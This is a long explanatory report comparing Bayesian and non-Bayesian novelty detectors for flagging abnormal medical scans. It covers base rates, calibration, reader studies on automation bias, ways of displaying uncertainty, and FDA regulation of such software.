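# Uncertainty in clinical AI tools that flag abnormal scans: Bayesian and non-Bayesian novelty detectors compared

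## What a novelty detector outputs and what uncertainty means

A novelty detector is a model that learns from normal examples and then scores how much each new example differs from them. In radiology, the examples are scans, and a high score marks a scan that may show disease, including diseases that never appeared in the training data. Researchers also use the terms anomaly detector and outlier detector. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues distinguish novelty detection from anomaly detection in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Novelty detection assumes that every training example is normal, while anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal ones included by accident. They add that most papers do not make this distinction.

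Common novelty detectors include isolation forests, one-class support vector machines and autoencoders, and each usually returns one number per scan. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) contrasts this kind of point output, which doesn't include its uncertainty, with a prediction that is a whole probability distribution. Uncertainty quantification adds a number or range to each output to show the user how far to rely on it. Bayesian detectors calculate this number or range from many plausible sets of model parameters instead of a single best set, while other detectors need an added step to produce it.

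### From image to score to flag

In *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on brain CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images) from 34,085 healthy people. Their model redraws each new scan as the closest normal-looking brain. The anomaly score is the difference in density between the original and the redrawn version. A haemorrhage raises the score because the redrawn brain lacks it. At a second hospital, scans without an emergency averaged 14.5 and scans with one averaged 118.5, though scores varied widely in both groups. A score of this type can also rise for reasons other than disease. Salehi and colleagues point out that a perfect reconstruction shifted by a single pixel produces a large error.

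Finck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2022) describe a simpler design in *Faster and Better*. They aligned 191 normal head CTs to one template and calculated the normal range of densities for every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). A new scan's score is the share of the brain's volume whose density falls outside that range. A score of 0.04 therefore means that 4% of the brain has an unusual density, not that the patient has a 4% chance of disease.

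The tool flags a scan when its score reaches a chosen threshold. Some tools derive the threshold from the contamination factor, which is the assumed share of anomalies in the data. Lee and colleagues used a separate set of labelled scans and picked the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of abnormal scans that the tool flags) and specificity (the share of normal scans that it doesn't flag). At the second hospital, this threshold gave a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 81%. A lower threshold that caught every emergency in the tuning data raised sensitivity there to 96% but reduced specificity to 47%, so the tool flagged more than half of the scans without an emergency.

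Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to choosing a cutoff by that sum because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which they almost never are in medicine. They want the cutoff to be based on the medical consequences of each error.

### Why hospitals want one, and where they put it

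The usual alternative is a supervised model, which learns from labelled examples of a particular disease. Such a model detects only the types of finding in its training data, as *Generative adversarial network–based reconstruction of healthy anatomy for anomaly detection* points out for brain CT. Large annotated datasets do not exist for scarce or previously unseen diseases, according to *AREPAS* (2025). Normal scans are much easier to obtain. For a competition on early cancer of the gullet, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,937 training images without a cancerous or precancerous growth and 158 with one, as described in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*. Training on healthy scans also spares experts from outlining lesions voxel by voxel, as the review *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) stresses.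 However, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their detector did not perform as well as supervised models.

A detector's output can set the order in which scans are read. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, moving flagged scans to the front of the queue cut the median wait for an emergency scan from about seven minutes to 70.5 seconds. But the tool missed 44 of the 197 emergencies, and those scans waited a median of 71 seconds longer than before.

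A detector can also serve as a second reader, showing the radiologist its result during the reading. Finck and colleagues had four neuroradiologists read 80 head CTs with and without the tool's labels and heat maps. The readers misclassified scans as normal or abnormal in 11 of 320 readings without the tool and in 3 with it. All the scans came from one scanner and half were abnormal, a much higher share than in routine practice, so the study is weak evidence of how much the tool would help there.

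The remaining use is to screen scans before they reach another model. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) gives the example of an image archive that sends a scan of another body part to lung tumour software. Without a screen, the software may return a spurious probability, as *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike anything in the training data, whether or not it shows disease. A flag from the screen means that the scan is unsuitable for the software, and the patient may be healthy.

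### The same flag in two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals install the same detector with the same threshold. At both, it flags 80% of abnormal scans and 5% of normal ones. Hospital A mostly screens healthy people, while hospital B receives patients whom other doctors suspect of being ill.

| Per 1,000 scans | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans | 20 | 200 |
| Abnormal scans flagged | 16 | 160 |
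| Normal scans flagged | 49 | 40 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 16 of 65, about 25% | 160 of 200, 80% |
| Chance that an unflagged scan is abnormal | 4 of 935, about 0.4% | 40 of 800, 5% |

The right response to the same score, above the same threshold, would differ between the two hospitals. In hospital A, three out of four flags are false alarms. In hospital B, most flags are correct, but one in twenty unflagged scans is abnormal, so the absence of a flag is weak reassurance.

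Bayes' rule gives the general form. The prior is the probability of disease before the result, here 2% or 20%, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. If π stands for the prior, then

P(abnormal | flag) = P(flag | abnormal) × π / [P(flag | abnormal) × π + P(flag | normal) × (1 − π)]

Training on normal scans informs only one of these terms, P(flag | normal). Estimates of how often abnormal scans set off a flag, and of how common such scans are, have to come from another source. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* about models that estimate how likely an image is among familiar ones. This likelihood alone does not give the probability that the image comes from elsewhere. In one of their experiments with everyday photographs, detection improved steadily as they made the model fit the familiar images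 worse.

Real results are consistent with this arithmetic. The winning model in Jaspers and colleagues' competition was set to catch 90% of the growths. On the full test set, where about 12% of images were abnormal, 32% of its flags were correct. When the organisers resampled the images to one abnormal per hundred normal, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance, the figure fell to 3.5%. All the entries were supervised classifiers, but the formula applies however a tool arrives at its flags. For Lee and colleagues' brain CT detector, 153 of 458 flags (33%) were correct at a hospital where 11% of scans were emergencies.

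### Calibration, and why AUC does not measure it

A tool that outputs probabilities is calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the scans given a 20% probability of being abnormal are abnormal. If the maker of the detector above printed "25% chance of disease" next to every flag, that figure would be calibrated in hospital A but far too low in hospital B.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured this effect with classifiers for 30 medical image tasks. They varied how common each class was at deployment, up to a ratio of ten to one. Calibration error generally grew as the class frequencies moved further from those in the development data, and cutoffs tuned on that data were no longer the best. Recalibrating with an estimate of the new class frequencies kept the error close to zero.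 However, this recalibration needs labelled examples of every class, and novelty detectors are often chosen because labelled abnormal scans are scarce.

Most studies of detectors report a different measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal scan scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in their data and would stay the same if all its probabilities were divided by 100. But a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then get an estimate below 1%, and surgeons who followed it would forgo the more extensive operation she needs.

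The AUC also does not depend on how common disease is. Hospitals A and B would measure the same value, and the competition winner had an AUC of 0.920 even though only 3.5% of its flags were correct. Van Calster and colleagues seem right that the AUC measures ranking properly and that the mistake is to treat it as a measure of trustworthiness. They disagree with researchers who conclude that the AUC is misleading when disease is rare.

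### Where the uncertainty comes from

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a patient may move during an MRI and blur the image, so that a small lesion and a smudge look alike. Training on thousands more blurred scans would not settle which one the image shows, but repeating the scan might. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) lists reconstruction artefacts in MRI and low contrast in X-rays among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty.

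Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. If a detector was trained on very few scans of children, it may give a child's normal anatomy a high or low score depending on chance variation in training, and adding a few hundred normal paediatric scans would reduce that uncertainty. *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* (Fan, 2025) argues that doctors need to know which source of uncertainty affects a result, because a single confidence figure doesn't show whether the cause is a poor image or a type of patient missing from the training data.

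Bayesian methods express epistemic uncertainty through a prior and a posterior over the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One parameter might be the average density of healthy tissue at one spot in the brain. The prior spreads probability over the values that seem possible before training. The posterior gives the probabilities after training, and is wide after five normal scans and narrow after five thousand. The 25% in hospital A is also a posterior under Bayes' rule, but it describes a patient rather than the model.

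Distribution shift is a difference between the scans used to develop a tool and the scans it is later used on. A new scanner can cause it, as can an outbreak that makes a disease more common. For the brain CT detector of Lee and colleagues, the shift was in age. The healthy people in its training set were 42.9 years old on average, while the emergency patients at the second hospital were 60.3. Normal ageing changes the brain, so some older patients could score high without any disease. Distribution shift can raise epistemic uncertainty, but does not always. For example, if hospital B received the same types of scans as hospital A but in different proportions, no single image would reveal the change.

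### Uncertainty as the score and uncertainty about the verdict

Papers on novelty detection use the word "uncertainty" for two quantities. Some use the model's uncertainty as the anomaly score, treating a scan as anomalous when the uncertainty is high. *MedSAD-CLIP* (2026) cites a medical example, a Bayesian version of the U-Net (a neural network that gives an output for every pixel). Its developers trained it on healthy data and treated high epistemic uncertainty as a sign of abnormal anatomy. Other papers mean uncertainty about whether the tool was right to flag a scan.

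Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification*, stress the difference between a novelty score and the uncertainty about that score. They say earlier work on Bayesian autoencoders used uncertainty only as a score, so users could not tell when to distrust the result.

A scan's anomaly score and the uncertainty about whether to flag it can rank scans in opposite orders. Suppose a detector flags scans that score above 0.60, and the posterior yields ten plausible versions of it. A scan with a large haemorrhage scores between 0.90 and 0.94 in all ten. A faintly unusual scan scores between 0.45 and 0.80, with an average of 0.62, and four versions would not flag it. Using the average score, the detector flags both scans. The uncertainty is low for the haemorrhage and high for the faint scan, which a radiologist would want to know. But if the spread between versions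 is used as the anomaly score, the faint scan ranks as more abnormal than the haemorrhage.

Li and colleagues similarly object that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which familiar label fits an image, so a model trained to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane with full confidence. In their tests on photographs, with cutoffs that accepted 95% of familiar images, common uncertainty scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. They also argue that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, so with unlimited data it would vanish even though unfamiliar images would still exist. Their experiments used classifiers with several labelled classes, so the failure rates do not carry over directly to detectors trained on healthy scans, but the argument about epistemic uncertainty is harder to dismiss.

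A tool can use uncertainty about its verdict to decide when to withhold that verdict and refer the case to a person, which is called a reject option. Finck and colleagues built a crude reject option from two thresholds, labeling any score between them "inconclusive". Of their 80 scans, 20 received this label, and all 20 were normal. The label depends only on where the score falls relative to the thresholds, so a scan from an unfamiliar scanner could score far above both and be labeled "pathological" with no sign of uncertainty.

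Even a good estimate of this uncertainty does not account for the base rate. In one version of Yong and Brintrup's method, the "anomaly probability" of a new example is the share of training examples that scored no higher. A scan that outscores 95% of the normal training scans gets 0.95, so about one in twenty new normal scans will also get 0.95 or more, which is the 5% false-flag rate of the two hospitals above. In hospital A, where the detector catches 80% of abnormal scans at that cutoff, about one in four scans flagged at 0.95 or more is abnormal.

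## Interviews and reader experiments: what clinicians need

When a detector gives a scan an "anomaly probability" of 0.95, the radiologist still has to decide how much to trust it for this patient. Begoli and colleagues (2019), Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), and Banerji and colleagues (2023) argued that medical AI tools should report uncertainty for each patient. A tool's average accuracy doesn't measure this, because it is the same for a patient who resembles thousands in the training data and for one who resembles none.

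*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025), which tests models that predict deaths in intensive care, describes how a model that does not state its uncertainty may make a confident prediction about a patient unlike any in its training data. If clinicians cannot tell such predictions from well-supported ones, they have reason to doubt all of them, and even a tool that is usually right becomes much less useful.

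The same paper recommends different actions for the two kinds of uncertainty. A prediction that is vague because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) may still be sound, and a doctor can use it. If the model has little evidence about similar patients (epistemic uncertainty), the doctor should disregard the prediction. In that case, the tool should make the uncertainty obvious or withhold the prediction, so that the prediction doesn't sway the doctor's decision.

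All of this assumes that clinicians will use uncertainty information as intended. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that they may ignore it if it is too complex or fits badly into their work, and treat the AI's output as simply correct or incorrect.

### What clinicians say they want

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about ways of explaining an AI diagnosis. 88% agreed that an explanation is important, and 64% agreed strongly. They preferred a box drawn around the finding together with a written report. However, when the survey included false AI diagnoses, half of the participants trusted them, so explanations did not reliably protect physicians from the tool's errors.

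Some clinicians ask directly to see uncertainty. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024), participants looked at two kinds of heat map that highlight the parts of an image that influenced its classification. Some wanted a confidence level for each highlighted region, and one asked for scales for the healthy and diseased segments. Others had trouble with the colours because of colour blindness. Nine participants trusted the maps' accuracy and seven did not.

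The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (2024) covers seven imaging studies. Four found that explanations were associated with greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. In one of the seven studies, Evans and colleagues showed pathologists which areas of an image had led to a high- or low-confidence prediction. About 70% of the pathologists agreed that the explanations increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed.

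These findings describe preferences and feelings. More trust is an improvement only when it is warranted, which a survey cannot establish. To test that, researchers have to give readers both right and wrong advice and count the readers' errors.

### How wrong advice changes a reading

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which guides the next step in care. A purported AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

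| Readers' experience | Number of readers | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the advice was correct. More experienced readers did better when it was wrong, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow advice that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

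The radiologists never read the mammograms without advice, a limitation that the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging also reported. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly on their own. If those mammograms were harder, their difficulty explains part of the drop, but probably not all 60 percentage points.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include unaided reading. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked every region scoring at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

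For the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images (0.44 against 0.47). Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib's team interpreted this as reduced search effort.

False marks did not cause similar harm, and the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 cases with a harmless mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes one normal mammogram in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the tool. Only two did so with the tool, even though it had placed three marks on the images, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the readers, but the study did not test this.

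The experiment was small, and almost half of the tool's outputs were deliberately made wrong. The readers also had little previous experience with AI, and all of them did the AI round second. It is still better evidence than the first experiment in one respect, because each reader served as their own comparison.

Other studies find that AI improves mammogram reading overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less time on the rest of the breast. Hall's *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (2026) describes a prospective study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists, in which AI raised the generalists' cancer detection rate to about the specialists' level.

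These results are compatible with Taib's. If a radiologist concentrates on the marked areas, reading improves when the marks are right and gets worse when the cancer is elsewhere. The tool can help a lot on average and still make particular cases worse, which is why clinicians would want to know how reliable it is on the scan at hand.

Experienced readers may be better able to do without that information. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 radiology residents assessed 15 synthetic breast cases alongside AI risk estimates. Their management recommendations were correct in 84.0% of evaluations when the estimate was concordant with the case and 67.3% when it was discordant. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%), so nearly all of the drop came from the early-stage residents. Yet the residents as a group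 were less confident in the discordant estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 2, compared with 4 for the concordant ones.

### When the tool shows its uncertainty

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the Radiological Society of North America's press release on the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, lists showing users the system's confidence as a possible safeguard, for example as a probability for each output. Experiments with this approach have had mixed results.

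The most favourable study comes from Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do, who presented it at the society's conference in late 2026. Standard mammography AI gives a malignancy score with no measure of its reliability. Their framework assigns each case to one of three zones. A positive AI result is reliable in the rule-in zone, and a negative result is reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, radiologists should rely on their own assessment.

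*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a mean sensitivity of 61.7% for unaided reading, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the framework, though the article's summary gives the last figure as 93%. The negative predictive value, the share of negative readings that are correct, was 66.4%, 71.1% and 94.6% respectively. Specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly between AI-assisted and unaided reading.

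A rise of more than 20 points over standard AI is large, but there is reason for caution because Hall does not report the number of readers or cases. The test set must also have contained a far higher proportion of cancers than routine screening does. The unaided negative predictive value means that about a third of the mammograms radiologists cleared did show cancer, whereas fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer in routine screening.

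The unchanged AUC also makes the result harder to interpret. If readers find many more cancers but rank the cases no better overall, they may simply have become more willing to call a mammogram suspicious, which would normally lower specificity. The study may also have been too small to detect a real change in specificity or AUC. Bahl says that larger reader studies and validation in diverse screening populations are necessary.

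Three zones also cannot help when a tool is confidently wrong. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes such a case from a Dutch study of a scheme in which radiologists read the exams that the AI is unsure about. The model gave a low score to the mammogram of a 52-year-old woman who had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer, and the scheme classed this prediction as certain. On the AI's reading alone, she would have had no further tests.

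*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports a web-based experiment in which 28 healthcare professionals made breast cancer decisions using a system that showed varying levels of explanation and confidence. High confidence scores substantially increased their trust, but also led them to rely on the system too much, and their diagnostic accuracy fell. A safeguard against automation bias should reduce this overreliance.

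*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a smaller test with five medical experts. Each expert saw nine blood cell images, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. The model was wrong on six of the nine, three times with high uncertainty and three times with low. The experts agreed with the wrong classification in 12 of 30 responses. Because the experts always saw an uncertainty score, the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

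The experts then saw an explanation of which parts of the image made the model uncertain. This raised their confidence in correct classifications and lowered it in wrong ones with high uncertainty. When the model was wrong but its uncertainty was low, the effect was mixed. In four responses, an expert became more confident in a wrong answer because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image.

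Asking doctors to judge the tool's reliability themselves has not clearly helped either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), a Japanese experiment outside imaging, ten physicians calibrated their trust in a diagnostic system case by case, and ten controls did not. The calibration group was right in 41.5% of answers and the control group in 46%, not a statistically significant difference. The calibration group judged the system's reliability correctly in 61.5% of cases. Their diagnoses were right in 54.5% of those cases and 20.8% of the others. This could mean that good calibration improves diagnosis, but easier cases could also produce the same pattern.

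Some experiments measure whether showing uncertainty makes a tool more pleasant or faster to use. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) describes 270 evaluations by nine physicians, who reviewed AI outlines of diseased tissue on MRI. With an uncertainty display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most among residents. Given the finding of Rezaeian and colleagues, more trust and faster review are good news only if the physicians still notice the bad outlines.

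Telling doctors to rely on their own judgement when the tool is uncertain is also a problem, because AI can change how sure they feel. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (2026), dental students and general dentists became more confident in both their right and their wrong answers with AI support, so their confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy. Dental radiologists kept a clearer gap between their confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings and mostly rose, while their BI-RADS category changed in only 9.7%. That study had no group that read twice without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from the second look.

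Researchers do not agree on who should decide an uncertain case. The framework of Kim and colleagues leaves the decision to the radiologist. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026) includes one scenario in which the AI makes the final decision in uncertain cases and another that combines the AI's and the radiologist's decisions. The combined approach raised the AUC from 83.0% for unaided reading to 88.4%. Letting the AI decide makes much more sense when the radiologist is uncertain than when the AI is.

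### Percentage, interval, category, heat map or silence

The same uncertainty can reach a radiologist in several forms. Hospital A, from the example in the previous section, found disease in 16 of 65 flagged scans. If it based its display on those 65 scans, the choices would look like this:

| Form | What the radiologist would see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "25% chance that this scan is abnormal" |
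| Frequency | "Of 65 flagged scans, 16 were abnormal" |
| Interval | "Between 16% and 36%" (a 95% interval for the share of flags that are right) |
| Category | "Uncertain: rely on your own reading" |
| Heat map | Colours over the regions where the result is least reliable |
| Silence | No flag |

Fan argues that a single confidence score, such as a percentage, can seem opaque and disconnected from clinical decisions. Frequencies may work better. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues on skin cancer screening, in which a frequency format helped users rely on the model more appropriately and reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

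Unlike either of these formats, an interval shows how firm an estimate is. Hospital A's 25% would be much firmer after 6,500 flags than after 65, but only the interval would change, by becoming narrower. Intervals are also harder to interpret. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* names differences in statistical literacy as one of the main obstacles to displaying intervals, variances and probabilities. It also cites a qualitative study of 17 lay people in which uncertainty information encouraged more deliberate reasoning and reduced overreliance. Radiologists with a queue of scans to read may have less time for such reasoning than lay people do.

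Categories such as the three zones replace the statistics with an instruction. They are quick to read, and the best result so far comes from a display of this type. Their weakness is that two nearly identical scans can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so the radiologist would see "reliable" for one and "uncertain" for the other.

Heat maps add information about location. Fan suggests uncertainty overlays for radiology and confidence intervals for risk predictions from health records. But an uncertainty map can mislead readers who mistake it for the heat map of abnormality that many novelty detectors already produce. A bright area on an abnormality map marks tissue that looks unusual, while on an uncertainty map it would mark tissue where the model's uncertainty is high. The chest imaging participants who asked for scales and confidence levels had trouble even with a single kind of map.

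Of the ways a tool can handle uncertainty, staying silent is the hardest to judge. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues that an advisory model should make a recommendation only when it is sufficiently confident, because clinicians have to check every suggestion and a confident wrong one may bias them. Marks do add reading time. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the median was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. But the same experiment found the greatest harm where the tool had left a cancer unmarked.

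Both arguments are reasonable, and they conflict because an empty screen can mean either that the tool found nothing or that its finding was too uncertain to display. A radiologist who wrongly assumes the tool found nothing will search less when a careful search matters most. A visible "no verdict" label would prevent this mistake without showing the radiologist a doubtful suggestion.

The experiments used different tasks, readers and models, so they cannot rank these forms against each other.

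### From classifiers to novelty detectors

Most of these studies used simulated advice or supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of a disease. Automation bias probably carries over to novelty detectors, because the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues responded to suggestions they believed came from an AI system, and the type of model could not have affected them.

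It is less clear that radiologists would handle a novelty detector's false flags as well. A mark on a mammogram shows a spot that may be cancer, and an experienced reader can check it. Because a novelty detector's flag doesn't specify what may be wrong, the reader might dismiss it sooner, or spend longer looking for the cause, which could be just an unfamiliar scanner. Finck and colleagues' experiment with head CTs did use a novelty detector, but the readers received labels and heat maps together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the "inconclusive" label.

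The experiments also give no reason to prefer Bayesian uncertainty to any other kind. A radiologist who sees the word "uncertain" cannot tell which calculation produced it, and the label's usefulness depends on whether it appears on the right scans.

The three-zone display would be difficult to build from a novelty detector's usual training data. To place a scan in the rule-in zone, the developer has to know how often positive results of that type are correct, and measuring that requires confirmed abnormal scans as well as normal ones.

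## Laws and guidance: what regulators ask for

The main American and European rules require manufacturers to provide evidence of how well a tool performs on average, and some also require them to state how precise that average is. None clearly requires them to report how reliable the result is for an individual scan, so a manufacturer may be able to leave that uncertainty off the radiologist's screen.

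### Why a scan detector is a medical device in the United States

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from medical device regulation. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), which it reissued on 29 January. Software must meet four criteria to qualify, and the first rules out any software intended to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image". A novelty detector for scans analyzes medical images, so it remains a device however well its output is explained.

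In one of its examples, FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis. If the same software also analyses the image, FDA regulates it. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told the trade publication AuntMinnie that he therefore expects the 2026 guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI (Carey, *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*).

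The guidance also contains FDA's most direct statement about uncertainty in individual cases. Under the fourth criterion, clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves. FDA therefore recommends that the output show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. In one example, software analyses the daily step counts of a patient with lung disease and alerts the clinician if days are missing or the counts vary widely.

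FDA's reasons include automation bias, which it divides into following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because people under time pressure have less chance to consider other information.

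However, this recommendation is for software that seeks the exemption, which a scan detector cannot get. Even where the recommendation applies, a clinician cannot tell from a warning about a missing input how likely the result is to be wrong.

### Triage and detection software

The FDA places most radiology AI in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Devices in this class usually have to meet "special controls", binding requirements specific to their device type. Federal regulations define separate types for software that moves urgent scans up the queue, software that marks suspicious regions, and software that helps characterise a finding.

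The regulation on triage software (21 CFR 892.2080) is the closest match for a detector that only reorders the queue. Such software may notify clinicians about a scan, but may not mark a location on the original image or remove a scan from the queue. Its labelling must report test results with their statistical uncertainty, for example as confidence intervals, and describe situations in which the device may fail. These requirements are binding, but they concern the tool's performance across many scans and do not include an uncertainty estimate for each scan.

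FDA can write new controls for a new type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists an order on software that analyses images from a swallowed capsule camera. The order's special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. FDA first applied this classification in December 2023 and added it to the federal regulations almost three years later.

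A detector for "any abnormality" might also need a new device type. The usual route to market, the 510(k), requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market with the same intended use. If no such device exists, the maker can request a new classification through the De Novo process. FDA could then set a special control on case-level uncertainty, which would bind later devices of the same type.

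### What the 2025 draft guidance recommends

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what device makers should submit. FDA appears not to have finalised it. The agency put the final version on its lower-priority B-list for fiscal 2026, though MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, head of FDA's device centre, still planned to issue it. AI was again among FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version would recommend what to submit rather than require it, except where it cites an existing law.

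In the draft, FDA asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate in the labelling, and for results broken down by groups such as age, sex, hospital and scanner. It calls a point estimate that ignores statistical uncertainty "not generally acceptable" in the main analysis. Makers should also explain how they chose any threshold and whether they calibrated the output. For continuous risk scores, the methods FDA suggests include calibration plots.

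FDA also says that information on output uncertainty is important "because it helps reviewers understand how to interpret device outputs". It proposes quantifying this uncertainty with repeatability and reproducibility studies. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same operator measures the same patient again with the same device, while reproducibility is how closely they agree across different operators and devices.

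These studies would catch some problems in a novelty detector, such as a score that jumps when the patient lies slightly differently in the scanner. But they would not detect a consistent error, such as giving a healthy older brain the same high score every time. The studies are also hard to do with CT because each repeat exposes the patient to more radiation. FDA acknowledges this problem and allows phantoms (test objects that stand in for patients) and simulated data where appropriate.

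In the draft, FDA does not ask makers to show radiologists the uncertainty for each scan. Makers who add metrics or visual displays should explain them in the labelling. FDA warns that poorly designed explanations can "significantly mislead users", and wants makers to test them with the people who will use them. It also says that the main evidence for imaging aids usually comes from reader studies, which compare clinicians' performance with and without the tool. A maker that adds an uncertainty display could therefore test it in the same study.

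FDA warns that a quality-control step may discard scans as "low quality" when they are difficult, which makes the tool look better than it is. The same problem can arise with a reject option, which lets a tool withhold its verdict on some scans. Suppose a detector withholds its verdict on 40 of 200 abnormal scans and flags 144 of the other 160. Its sensitivity is 90% on the scans it judged, but only 72% if the withheld scans count as misses. FDA recommends reporting the share of discarded scans and calculating this worst case. The worst case may be too pessimistic for a reject option, because a radiologist still reads the withheld scans, but it stops a maker from improving its figures by avoiding hard cases.

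### A precise average and an uncertain patient

The FDA's draft includes a fictitious submission for a model that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". The test included 25,000 patients, 5,000 of whom had the disease. The model's sensitivity was 84% (95% confidence interval, 82.9% to 85%). Its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, was 55.3% (interval, 54.1% to 56.4%).

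These intervals show how far the estimates might move if the maker repeated the study with other patients from the same population. A larger study would narrow them further, but a patient with a positive result would still have only about a 55% chance of having the disease.

That 55% is an average over everyone who tests positive. The disease is much more likely in a patient whose score is far above the threshold than in one whose score is barely above it, but in FDA's example both get the same message, which reports that Disease X is present and advises further evaluation. The only other outputs are that the disease is unlikely and that the recording failed its quality checks. FDA's sample submission therefore gives precise intervals for the population but gives each patient a single result with no interval.

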